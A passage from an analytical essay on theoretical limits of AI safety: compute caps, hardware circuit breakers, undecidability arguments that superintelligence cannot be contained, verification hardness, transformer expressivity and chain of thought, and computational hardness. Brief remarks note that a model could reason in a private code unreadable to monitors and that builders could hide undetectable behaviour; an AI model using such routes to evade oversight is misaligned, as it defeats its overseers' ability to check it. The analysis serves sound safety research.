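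| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 1× to 50× | about 7,800× | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 36 hours |
| 60× | MIRI | 2× to 200×, around a forecast of 20× | about 780 million× | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 1.3 seconds |

The last row is absurd as a forecast, and MIRI doesn't offer it as one. The rate of 60 describes how fast developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. One way is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't produce new ones. A cap meant to prevent systems more capable than today's should therefore erode more slowly than one meant to keep today's capabilities scarce.

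Even a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is a serious problem for a compute limit. After five years, a single H100, which anyone could own without monitoring under MIRI's draft, could match in seven weeks what the largest training run the draft allows can achieve today. Chips also get cheaper for the same performance, by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

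Governments would have to lower the threshold threefold every year to keep a given capability out of reach. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong and may be impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, equal to about two years' progress at the usual rate. So the draft also bans research towards more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

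### Would a cap slow research by itself?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) suggest that limits on compute might slow algorithmic progress considerably. They tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. By removing newer techniques from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed, they found that the techniques had together reduced the compute it needed by less than a factor of ten.

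They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from switching to transformers and better balancing model size with training data, both of which matter more in larger runs.

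Much of the AI progress that looked like steady invention may have come from companies training bigger models based on a few old ideas. If so, a cap on training compute would end those gains. It would also stop researchers from finding out which new ideas work only at large scale.

The evidence for this is thin, because the largest model tested had only 29 million weights. Epoch objects to extrapolating the results about five orders of magnitude beyond the tests. Epoch's author thinks better data explains much of the progress, and cites a year when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

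A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run would also leave researchers plenty of room to test new designs. It is nearly 80 times the 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues used for their extrapolation, so if a new design had an advantage like the transformer's, researchers could observe much of it in runs under the cap. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and a cap on each run wouldn't limit the number of experiments.

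How much a cap slows research matters more than its exact level. If research yields a sixfold improvement each year, setting the threshold ten times lower adds only about 15 months. If the cap slowed that to a twofold improvement each year, the total improvement over five years would fall from about 7,800-fold to 32-fold.

### Limits built into hardware

Some engineering limits require neither a treaty nor trust in the software. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) proposes hardware that restricts an AI system's speed, force and reach whatever its software does. Young compares this to a circuit breaker, which trips in response to the current, regardless of a program's goals.

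Young argues for this partly by claiming that no specification of a concept such as "harm" can be complete. Let O be the truth about what is harmful, and H(O) its entropy, the uncertainty about it in bits. Let S be the specification given to the AI, and I(O;S) the number of bits that S supplies about O. Young claims that I(O;S) < H(O) whenever H(O) is above zero. But by definition

I(O;S) = H(O) − H(O|S)

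where H(O|S) is the uncertainty that remains once S is known. The inequality therefore holds exactly when some uncertainty remains, which is just what it means for the specification to be incomplete. Young cites a theorem called the data processing inequality, but that rules out only I(O;S) > H(O). The rest comes from the premise that harm is external to the system and can't be fully captured, so this result is a restated assumption.

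Software fails often enough to justify physical limits as a backstop, and some of these limits are real hard bounds. Suppose a robot arm has 20 kilograms of moving parts and its gearing prevents any of them from moving faster than a quarter of a metre per second. Its kinetic energy can't exceed ½ × 20 × 0.25², or about 0.6 joules, whatever the software commands. An inspector can check the premise by measuring the arm, and the bound is low enough to rule out a violent blow. Young's three-page research agenda doesn't derive limits for any particular machine. Young suggests working with robotics laboratories to find out which safety limits on existing robots are physical and which depend on software.

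Young intends the proposal for AI with a body. A language model connected to the internet can do harm without exerting any force of its own. Sending a command to open a valve at a chemical plant takes almost no energy, because the plant supplies the force. The model might also persuade a person to open the valve. Although persuasion can't stop a circuit breaker from tripping, it can lead an operator to reset the breaker afterward.

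Physical limits can restrict the computers that such a system runs on. A breaker that holds a site to one megawatt also holds it to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second if its chips perform 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The breaker would then enforce the lower of the two speed bans in *How to Catch a GPU* without anyone having to know what the chips are doing. Thermodynamics allows far more efficient chips, which would raise the limit on FLOP per second. The breaker also doesn't affect a copy of the model running somewhere else. A physical limit on such a system's reach would have to restrict the site's connections to the outside and how much data can leave through them.

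## Undecidability and the claim that superintelligence cannot be contained

People could inspect a machine's program and run it only if it is harmless, instead of limiting the machine physically. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no such inspection can work for a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than the brightest people. Their argument relies on a theorem about ordinary computer programs that Alan Turing proved in 1936, and doesn't depend on the machine outwitting anyone.

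### From the halting problem to harm

The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Turing proved that this problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no single program can solve it correctly in every case.

Suppose somebody claims to have written a program, Halt(T, I), that outputs "yes" if program T stops on input I and "no" if it doesn't. A critic can use Halt to write another program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program T and checks whether T stops when given its own code as input. Contrary goes into an endless loop if Halt outputs "yes" and stops if Halt outputs "no". When Contrary is run on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what Halt predicts, so Halt gets this case wrong. A critic can write a version of Contrary for any other candidate for Halt, so every candidate gets at least one case wrong.

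Running T and waiting doesn't solve the problem. If T stops, we have the answer, but a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to AI using two functions. Harm(R, D) is true if running program R on input D would harm humans. The input can be as complex as the state of the world. Control(R, D) computes Harm(R, D), blocks the run if the result is true, and otherwise allows it. They define containing a machine as having a working Control for it.

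To show that Harm can't be computed, "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" constructs a program called HaltHarm. It takes a program T and an input I, runs T on I, and then runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time. T has no contact with the outside world and can't hurt anyone by itself, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T halts on I. Anyone who could compute Harm for HaltHarm, with T and I as its input, could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So the harming problem is undecidable (Theorem 1).

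For example, suppose T searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halts if it finds one. Mathematicians have been asking since 1742 whether such a number exists. Harm would have to answer that question to decide whether this run of HaltHarm is dangerous.

### What the theorem demands of an inspector

Theorem 1 is correct, and in some ways it assumes an easier job than real inspectors of AI systems have. Its inspector has the complete code, the complete state of the world and an exact definition of harm, while real inspectors have no such definition and know only a little about the state of the world.

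But the theorem requires control to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. Undecidability is no obstacle if an inspector is willing to block some harmless runs too. The inspector can allow only programs that come with a proof of harmlessness or, in the extreme case, allow nothing. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss complete isolation and object that it would forgo the benefits of the machine. Their theorem rules out only a filter that never makes a mistake in either direction, which is much less than the title of their paper suggests.

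Control also has to decide before the run starts. HaltHarm would be easy to contain during the run, since a guard could let T run indefinitely and block HarmHumans if the program ever reached it. Real harmful acts aren't labelled, so a guard may fail to recognise them, but that difficulty is unrelated to halting.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods exist for undecidable problems. They write that an inspector would, at best, face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". That would be an excellent result. The aircraft standard also allows some failures, at a rate of one per billion hours.

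The theorem is an assurance limit, so it restricts what an inspector can verify about a machine, not what the machine can do. It also applies when the inspector is itself an AI system, because that system is a program too.

### The assumption that the machine will run anything

Theorem 1 shows that no method works for all programs. But a superintelligence would be one particular program, and some programs are easy to check. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume (Assumption 2) that the machine's program R must be able to simulate any program on any input, that the possible states of the world D include all those inputs, and that R's language contains an operation that harms humans. They conclude in Corollary 3 that containment is incomputable.

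Under this assumption, R can replace HaltHarm. For every T and I there is supposed to be some state of the world in which R runs T on I and then harms people, so predicting R is as hard as predicting every program. This requires that R actually simulate any program it meets, not just that it be able to, and that the harmful operation depend on the outcome.

Any laptop can simulate any program that fits in its memory. If the laptop has no network connection, we can know that it won't send a command to a chemical plant without solving the halting problem. Being able to run any program makes a computer unpredictable in some respects, but it doesn't give the computer abilities that its hardware lacks. Corollary 3 derives the danger from Assumption 2, which already assumes that the superintelligence is willing to run arbitrary programs and has the means to cause harm, so the corollary comes close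 to restating the assumption.

### Rice's theorem and particular programs

Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about what a program does, such as whether it ever prints the letter X. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no single method answers the question correctly for all programs. The proof uses the same trick as HaltHarm, with the chosen behaviour in place of harm. The theorem doesn't cover questions about how the code is written, such as how many lines it has, which anyone can count.

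Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude from Rice's theorem that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived, since displaying superintelligence is another property of a program's behaviour. This argument has the same weakness, because a test that can't detect intelligence in every possible program could still work on the programs that companies build.

Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published a reply. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that a program which prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, despite what Rice's theorem implies about programs in general. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Engineers routinely work out what particular programs will do, and they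 have proved that an operating system meets its specification.

CSER also challenges Assumption 2 directly, since developers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that people who could in principle carry out any program still choose what to do for reasons. It claims only that prediction is possible in principle, and warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences, which it calls a great potential source of risk.

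Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated much of this. They note that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program is correct, works for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. They think superintelligence can't be restricted this way, because its developers will write it in a general-purpose language, give it powerful sensors and use the state of the world as its input. Otherwise, they argue, it couldn't help with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change.

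The point about programming languages is weak, because the program that prints "I am not dangerous" can be written in a general-purpose language too. The point about inputs is better, because proving something about a train scheduler is far easier than proving something about a system that reads the news and talks to millions of people. But this is a judgement about how hard verification will be in practice, and the theorem gives it no extra support.

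Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which offer some support to each side. A busy beaver is the Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No method can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper came out, the five-state case was still open. The best machine known wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, but this was unproven. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge produced a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine does better. So people can solve individual cases of an undecidable problem, but it took them 35 years to prove that the five-state machine found in 1989 was the best.

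### Building from parts that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI. They propose that developers instead start from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way would also have the property, and developers could build an unlimited number of them.

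The method works very well for halting. If two programs always stop, a program that runs one after the other also always stops, and so does one that repeats them a fixed number of times. A forward pass does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so it always stops too.

This approach works less well for harmlessness, because harmless parts can combine into something harmful. One program might look up a person's home address for a courier, and another might post text on a public website. Each is acceptable alone, but connecting them could expose someone to a stalker. Melo and colleagues don't offer a list of operations that keep a system harmless however anyone combines them, and it's doubtful that a useful one exists.

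Their more practical suggestion is a filter. A judge function J(i, o) takes an input i and an output o and decides whether the output is acceptable. If it isn't, the system replaces it with a standard output that the judge accepts. As long as the network and the judge both halt, every output that leaves the system is acceptable according to J. The safety this guarantees depends entirely on J, and defining a J that recognises every harmful output would already solve most of the problem. Melo and colleagues say that defining J is the main difficulty in practice.

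### A neural network as a finite function

Rice's theorem applies only to programs with infinitely many possible inputs or unlimited memory. A language model with fixed weights and a fixed context length (the amount of text it can take in at once) has neither, so it is a finite function and every question about its outputs is decidable. An inspector could in principle run the model on every possible input and check each result.

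Suppose the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens. The number of full-length inputs is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Even if it needed only one operation per input, it would take about 2 × 10⁴⁹⁴⁹ seconds to check every input, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

Real contexts are much longer than 1,000 tokens. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) compares the largest to a full library shelf of text. A context of one million tokens would allow 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ inputs.

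The obstacle is therefore the amount of computation a check requires, not undecidability, and decidability is of no practical help. An inspector can reduce the computation by treating large groups of inputs together, but exact checking is NP-complete even for simple properties of common networks, so researchers don't expect any method to be fast in every case. Cryptographic results also suggest that a model's builder could hide behaviour in it that no computationally feasible inspection would find.

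The same distinction applies to any real computer. A machine with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ᴹ steps without outside input, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Halting is therefore decidable for a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, but the inspector might have to wait for about 10 to the power of 39 billion steps.

### Tools and external memory

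A model with tools can write notes to a file, read them back later and run programs. If its storage can grow without limit, the whole system can carry out any computation, with the model as its control unit and the files as its memory. Rice's theorem then applies to the system, even though each forward pass is still a finite function.

An ordinary case shows this. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to run a certain program and to delete a database once the program finishes. Whether the agent deletes the database depends on whether the program halts, so the case has the same structure as HaltHarm, with a language model carrying out the steps.

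Developers can deal with this case by changing the premises. If the software stops every program after an hour, an inspector can find out what a program does by running it for an hour on an isolated machine. If the agent has no permission to delete databases, the inspector doesn't need to run anything. Both measures make the agent less useful, because some legitimate programs take longer than an hour and some databases need to be deleted.

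A time limit doesn't help when an agent's behaviour depends on the outside world. An agent that reads web pages will act on whatever is on them that day, and an inspector can't run it in advance on pages that nobody has written yet. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the inspector D, the entire state of the world. In practice, most attempts to predict an agent will fail because the inspector lacks D, long before the halting problem becomes an obstacle.

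### A program that waits for the AI's verdict

Newer impossibility theorems reach broader conclusions about AI, and these depend heavily on how the theorems define safety and intelligence. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. The paper calls a system safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume that it is safe. A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem that a human can provably solve.

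Their proof uses a program much like Contrary. The program queries the AI system on whether the program itself always stops. If the system answers yes, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A safe system can't answer yes, because the answer would then be false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who assumes that the system is safe can prove this in a few lines. That person has solved a problem that the system can't, so the system is not an AGI.

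The proof is valid, but a person would fail the same test with the roles reversed. A program that loops forever if Alice says it stops would defeat Alice in the same way, and an AI system that could rely on her honesty would get the answer right. Under the definition, failing one such question disqualifies a system, even if it surpasses people at everything else. Training the system to handle the question doesn't help, as Panigrahy and Sharan point out, because someone can write a new program that consults the new version.

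They also prove a version for finite problems. For any time limit, there is a program that a person can quickly prove will not stop within the limit, but a safe system needs almost all of that time to say so. They stress that these are worst cases, and that looser definitions of safety and trust may be good enough in practice. Their definition of safety has little to do with harm, since a system could sabotage a power station without making a false claim.

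### Theorems that assume safety is rare

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims to give five independent proofs that safe and highly capable AI is impossible. One of them contains a sound result about how hard it is to verify safety. It uses a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and a system that behaves safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations of values. Checking this is coNP-complete, which means one combination that makes the formula false is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but nobody expects a method that quickly confirms every safe system.

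Yao extends this to systems that may fail occasionally, but the proof covers only failure rates below 2⁻ᵐ. For m = 100 that is about 10⁻³⁰, far stricter than the 10⁻⁹ that Yao thinks society will demand. The threshold falls as m grows, so the gap between it and 10⁻⁹ widens as systems become more complex. If inputs arrive at random, three billion tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹. That is a lot of testing, but it is possible, though it gives no protection against someone who searches for bad inputs.

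Other proofs in the paper are circular. One is meant to show that training will almost never reach a safe system, but it relies on an axiom that safe systems form a set so thin that a typical training path would miss it. In another, the result that only one in 2^(2ᵐ) possible systems is safe follows from the assumption that exactly one is safe. Rarity also wouldn't prove that safe systems are hard to build. Only one of the possible functions adds two numbers correctly, and engineers easily build it because they don't choose functions at random.

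Yao tries to prove that safe systems are rare, but the proof contains a mistake. Yao gives each network a safety margin that changes continuously with its weights, and counts the network as safe if its margin is at least ε. Yao then claims that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can always push the margin below ε. But continuity implies that a small enough change cannot do this to a network whose margin is above ε. If the required margin is 0.1 and a network has 0.2, all sufficiently similar networks are also safe, so the safe set has positive volume. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 simple random systems (0.372%) met a looser safety threshold. That share is small, but it is evidence against the idea that safe systems are impossible to find.

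Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the narrower claim that some prompts will evade any filter designed to block harmful ones. However, the proof only shows that a filter can't verify that no short program can output a particular prompt. A filter can block a prompt without verifying this. People do keep finding ways around filters, and their attacks, rather than the proof, are the evidence that filters can be evaded.

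### Soundness, completeness and tractability

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in 2026, also derives unpredictable behaviour from the theorems of Turing and Kurt Gödel, for any AI that is a "sufficiently expressive" formal system. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, spells out what such a premise involves. An AGI, in this paper, is a system that can carry out any computation and can modify itself without restriction. No method of checking such systems can have all three of the following properties:

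- *soundness*: it never certifies an unsafe system
- *completeness*: it certifies every safe system
- *tractability*: it always gives its answer in a reasonable time

The paper argues that the proposal by Melo and colleagues doesn't avoid this problem. It grants that exhaustive search can in principle check a single fixed, finite system. But Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds across all finite systems. A developer normally needs a guarantee only for the system about to go into use. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system that rewrites itself could become any other finite system, and proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system will still be safe after its next modification. This result applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe.

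The paper then claims that a lasting certificate is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. This doesn't follow. Suppose a program rewrites itself every day so that, starting from zero, it prints a number one higher than the day before. Its behaviour never stops changing, but it's easy to prove that it will never print a negative number. The paper also defines any system that stops changing as narrow AI, so a language model with frozen weights would count as narrow even if it could do every job a person can.

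The trade-off is real, but developers can choose to give up completeness. They can refuse to run any new version that arrives without a proof of safety, and give the checker a fixed time to verify each proof. They would then reject some safe versions, but they would never approve an unsafe one, provided the proof covers the right property. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such an arrangement and counts the lost abilities as its drawback. The theorem doesn't show how large that loss is, and it can be small for software that engineers design with a proof in mind.

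Gumbau Mezquita also states that a system can be safe even if its safety can't be verified. No general method could rule out the harm, but according to the paper, whether a particular system ever does it is an empirical question.

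## Computational hardness as a limit on what a network can do

People often can't check an AI system because doing so would take too much computation. Computation also limits the system itself, which can't solve a problem that takes more steps than it has. Several writers have tried to derive a limit on AI capability from this. The most solid result concerns a single forward pass.

### What one forward pass can't do

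Most language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once and updates each token with a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. A longer text increases the computation in each layer but not the number of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that one forward pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class is defined using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. A circuit's depth is the longest path from input to output. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) compares depth to the running time of a program on an idealised, fully parallel computer. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than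 a fixed power of the length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, count how many are 1, and compare the total with a threshold.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that proofs of this kind build a small circuit of fixed depth for each part of a layer and join the circuits together. The circuits need counting gates to compute the averages in each layer. Since the number of layers doesn't depend on the text, neither does the total depth. Merrill and Sabharwal assume only that the network uses at most about log n bits for each number when the text has n tokens. Real networks use a fixed number of bits, so for very long texts the assumption allows more bits than they use.

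TC⁰ includes many problems, such as multiplying two long numbers, but it seems to exclude problems in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose we have a list of n shuffles of five cups and want to know where each cup ends up. A person would go through the list and update the order after each shuffle. Nobody knows a family of fixed-depth circuits that can do this for every n, and Li, Liu and colleagues report in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that researchers widely believe there is none. Such a family does exist for four cups. Merrill and Sabharwal's list of problems that one pass can't solve exactly includes systems of linear equations, planning problems, and finding out whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

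These exclusions rest on conjectures. For linear equations, the conjecture is that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Complexity theorists generally believe this, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that the question is open. So although one forward pass certainly lies within TC⁰, these problems are only very likely to lie outside it.

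The theorem also concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs. A network with many layers may follow the cups correctly through dozens of shuffles, and the theorem doesn't establish how many shuffles it takes for the network to start failing. Developers could avoid the limit with a less parallel design, but parallelism makes it practical to train networks at today's scale. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel design will have similar limits.

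### Writing out the steps

The theorem stops applying once a model reads its own output. In the cup problem, a model can write down the order of the cups after each shuffle, and a single pass can easily work out each new order from the previous one. These written steps are called a *chain of thought*.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of steps a transformer takes affects which problems it can solve. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small at best. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can solve the cup problem and any other problem that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

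Their construction makes a transformer imitate a Turing machine, writing one token for each step of the machine. The text records everything the machine has done to its memory tape. To read the tape, the network adds up the machine's past movements to find its current position, then looks back for the last symbol the machine wrote there. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits, showing that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. They also trained transformers on several serial tasks, including composing shuffles. Models that wrote out steps succeeded even with few layers, while those that didn't needed many layers or failed.

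Such theorems show that suitable weights exist, which doesn't guarantee that training will find them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that training with rewards only for the final answer can find them on one chain-following task, provided the training data is right.

Each step takes a forward pass, so long computations require a lot of compute and time. If a computation takes a billion steps on a Turing machine, a model with 100 billion weights would need 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to imitate it, at about 200 billion FLOP per token. At 100 tokens per second, this would take nearly four months, whereas a laptop could do the work in seconds. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running so many passes of a large transformer is "likely intractable in practice".

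*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each attention operation looks at a single position in the text. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), the number of chain-of-thought steps such a model needs to multiply two numbers, find a median, or tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s is at least proportional to the input's length. This bound applies to the last problem even though it is in TC⁰.

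Tools remove most of this cost, since a model can write a short program and have an ordinary computer run it.

The limit on a single pass may still be useful for safety. If a task requires many dependent steps, a model can't do it in one pass and has to write the steps down, where people might read them. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) formalize this by defining a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. They prove that a model can't exceed this ceiling when its chain of thought is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the original, such as filler words.

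Researchers trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem with up to 128 shuffles. The models solved every length with their chain of thought, but did no better than chance when the researchers erased it. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, erasing the chain lowered larger models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows how well a model could do on those problems without a chain, so the drop may partly reflect that the models had learned to rely on one, rather than that the problems require it.

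The theorem also doesn't require the written steps to be honest or readable, so a model could reason in a private code. A developer could feed the network's internal numbers back into it instead of tokens, which would allow long serial reasoning without any text to inspect.

### A claimed ceiling on AI agents

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) claims that language models and agents built on them can't carry out or check tasks above a fairly low level of complexity. The paper drew press attention months after it appeared, but, as Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds* notes, it has not been peer-reviewed.

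The Sikkas estimate that a model needs about N² × d operations to process a text of N tokens, each represented by d numbers. Their theorem is that if a prompt contains a task that takes n³ operations or more, where n is less than N, the model will "unavoidably hallucinate". They cite a classic theorem that some problems solvable in a given amount of time can't be solved in much less.

But N² × d is at best an estimate of the operations in one pass, and a model that writes a thousand tokens makes a thousand passes. The estimate is also far too low for one pass. The Sikkas measured a small Llama model that represents each token by 3,072 numbers, and found that it performed about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt. Their formula gives less than a million.

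Their examples don't support the theorem either. One task is to list every string of k tokens that can be formed from a set of n. There are nᵏ such strings, but the model makes a new pass for every token it writes, so its computation grows with the list. They also think a model can't count the strings, though the answer is nᵏ. Another task that supposedly exceeds the limit is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. The matrices contain 2n² numbers, so a prompt that includes them has at least 2n² tokens. For n = 100, the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens, so N² is at least 400 million, well above the million multiplications the task takes.

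The Sikkas doubt that chains of thought help, partly because each pass through the network is as limited as before. But Merrill and Sabharwal showed that many limited passes can together perform any computation in P. The Sikkas' other reason is that models can't write enough tokens, which is true for some tasks. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, for example, takes 1,048,575 moves. But a token budget is a soft limit, and a model can instead write a program of a few lines that prints all the moves.

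There is a sound version of their argument. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer that writes t steps on an input of length n can't solve problems that need much more than t² + n² steps on a Turing machine. This is a hard bound on the model alone, but it doesn't limit the whole system if the model can run programs.

The Sikkas accept that models combined with other software can do more, and Vishal Sikka told Wired, in remarks that Futurism quotes, that people can build components around language models that overcome the limits. Financial Express' *The ceiling problem* defends the paper by arguing that a model which can't detect when a task exceeds its abilities may fail to use a calculator when it needs one. The worry is reasonable, but it concerns what a model has learned, and testing is a better way to investigate that than counting operations.

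The claim about checking is based on the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of n cities. According to the Sikkas, to confirm that a route is the shortest, a checker must compare it with all (n − 1)!/2 possible routes, about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20 cities. This assumes that the checker can't use heuristics or bounds calculated in advance. The assumption excludes the methods that would make checking feasible, so the claim only restates it.

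### Hard problems that people solve anyway

The travelling-salesman problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance, and researchers don't expect to find one. The venture capital firm Pebblebed uses problems like this to argue against extreme measures to stop superintelligence. Its *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* argues that no machine can solve them efficiently, however clever it is. Pebblebed also argues that engineers could build barriers for AI out of hard problems, and that even without such barriers an AI system would keep running into hard problems, as people do. Pebblebed admits that it has no precise derivation connecting hardness to AI safety.

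The argument depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have answers that are quick to check but no quick method for finding them. Nearly all experts believe the conjecture, but it concerns only the worst case. It implies that every fast method fails on some instances of an NP-hard problem, but not that those instances come up in practice.

Typical cases of the travelling-salesman problem are far easier to solve than the worst cases. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes an instance from chip design at Bell Laboratories with about 10 to the power of 386,500 possible tours. A program called Concorde found the shortest one in 2005–06. Helsgaun, Chvátal and colleagues then certified that no tour is shorter, in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (2009). The Sikkas thought this kind of check required brute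 force.

Programs like Concorde divide the possible tours into groups and calculate, for each group, a length that no tour in it can beat. If the program already has a tour at least that short, it can discard the whole group. For a tour of 49,687 British pubs, the search needed only 557,271 subproblems, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. It still took 250 years of processor time, spread over many processors. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes a later solution to a larger problem.

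Although the traveling salesman problem is NP-hard, better algorithms and faster computers have greatly raised the record for an exact solution. The record was 67 cities in 1975, by the University of Waterloo's count, and more than a thousand times that by 2006.

Exact solutions are also rarely necessary. According to the University of Waterloo, David Johnson found a tour of the 85,900 points in 1991 that was 142,514,146 units long. The shortest possible tour is 142,382,641 units, so Johnson's was within 0.1% of the optimum about 15 years before anyone knew what the optimum was. Some NP-hard problems are harder to approximate, and for a few of them even a rough approximation is NP-hard, though this too is a result about worst cases.

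Mathematical research is similar. Deciding whether a statement has a proof below a given length is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works for every statement. People and AI systems find proofs anyway, because the statements they work on have structure they can exploit, and they can switch to another statement when they get stuck.

An AI system can outdo people by finding better solutions than they do, even if those solutions aren't optimal. Chess programs beat every human player, although nobody has worked out perfect play. People face the same hard problems as machines, so hardness gives them no advantage over a machine that is better at finding approximate solutions. Hardness would protect people only if causing harm required solving a hard instance exactly, and Pebblebed gives no reason to think that a harmful act such as seizing a power grid would require this.

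### Trying every key

In cryptography, hardness can bind. AES-256, a widely used cipher, scrambles a file with a secret key of 256 bits. A thief who has the file but not the key could try all 2²⁵⁶ keys, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. An ordinary computer that merely counts through them has to overwrite at least one bit per key. At Landauer's limit and 300 kelvin, this takes

1.2 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules

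The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the count would use nearly 3 × 10²² years of its output. On average, the thief would find the key halfway through, after using nearly 1.5 × 10²² years of that output.

A reversible computer could avoid the energy limit, but the limits on speed would still apply. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ years to try every key, even if it could test each one in a single operation. A computer of the same kind with the mass of the Earth would need 36 seconds, so the bound also assumes, fairly safely, that nobody can build one. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would need only about 2¹²⁸ steps, but it would have to perform them one after another, which would take about 10²² years at a billion steps per second.

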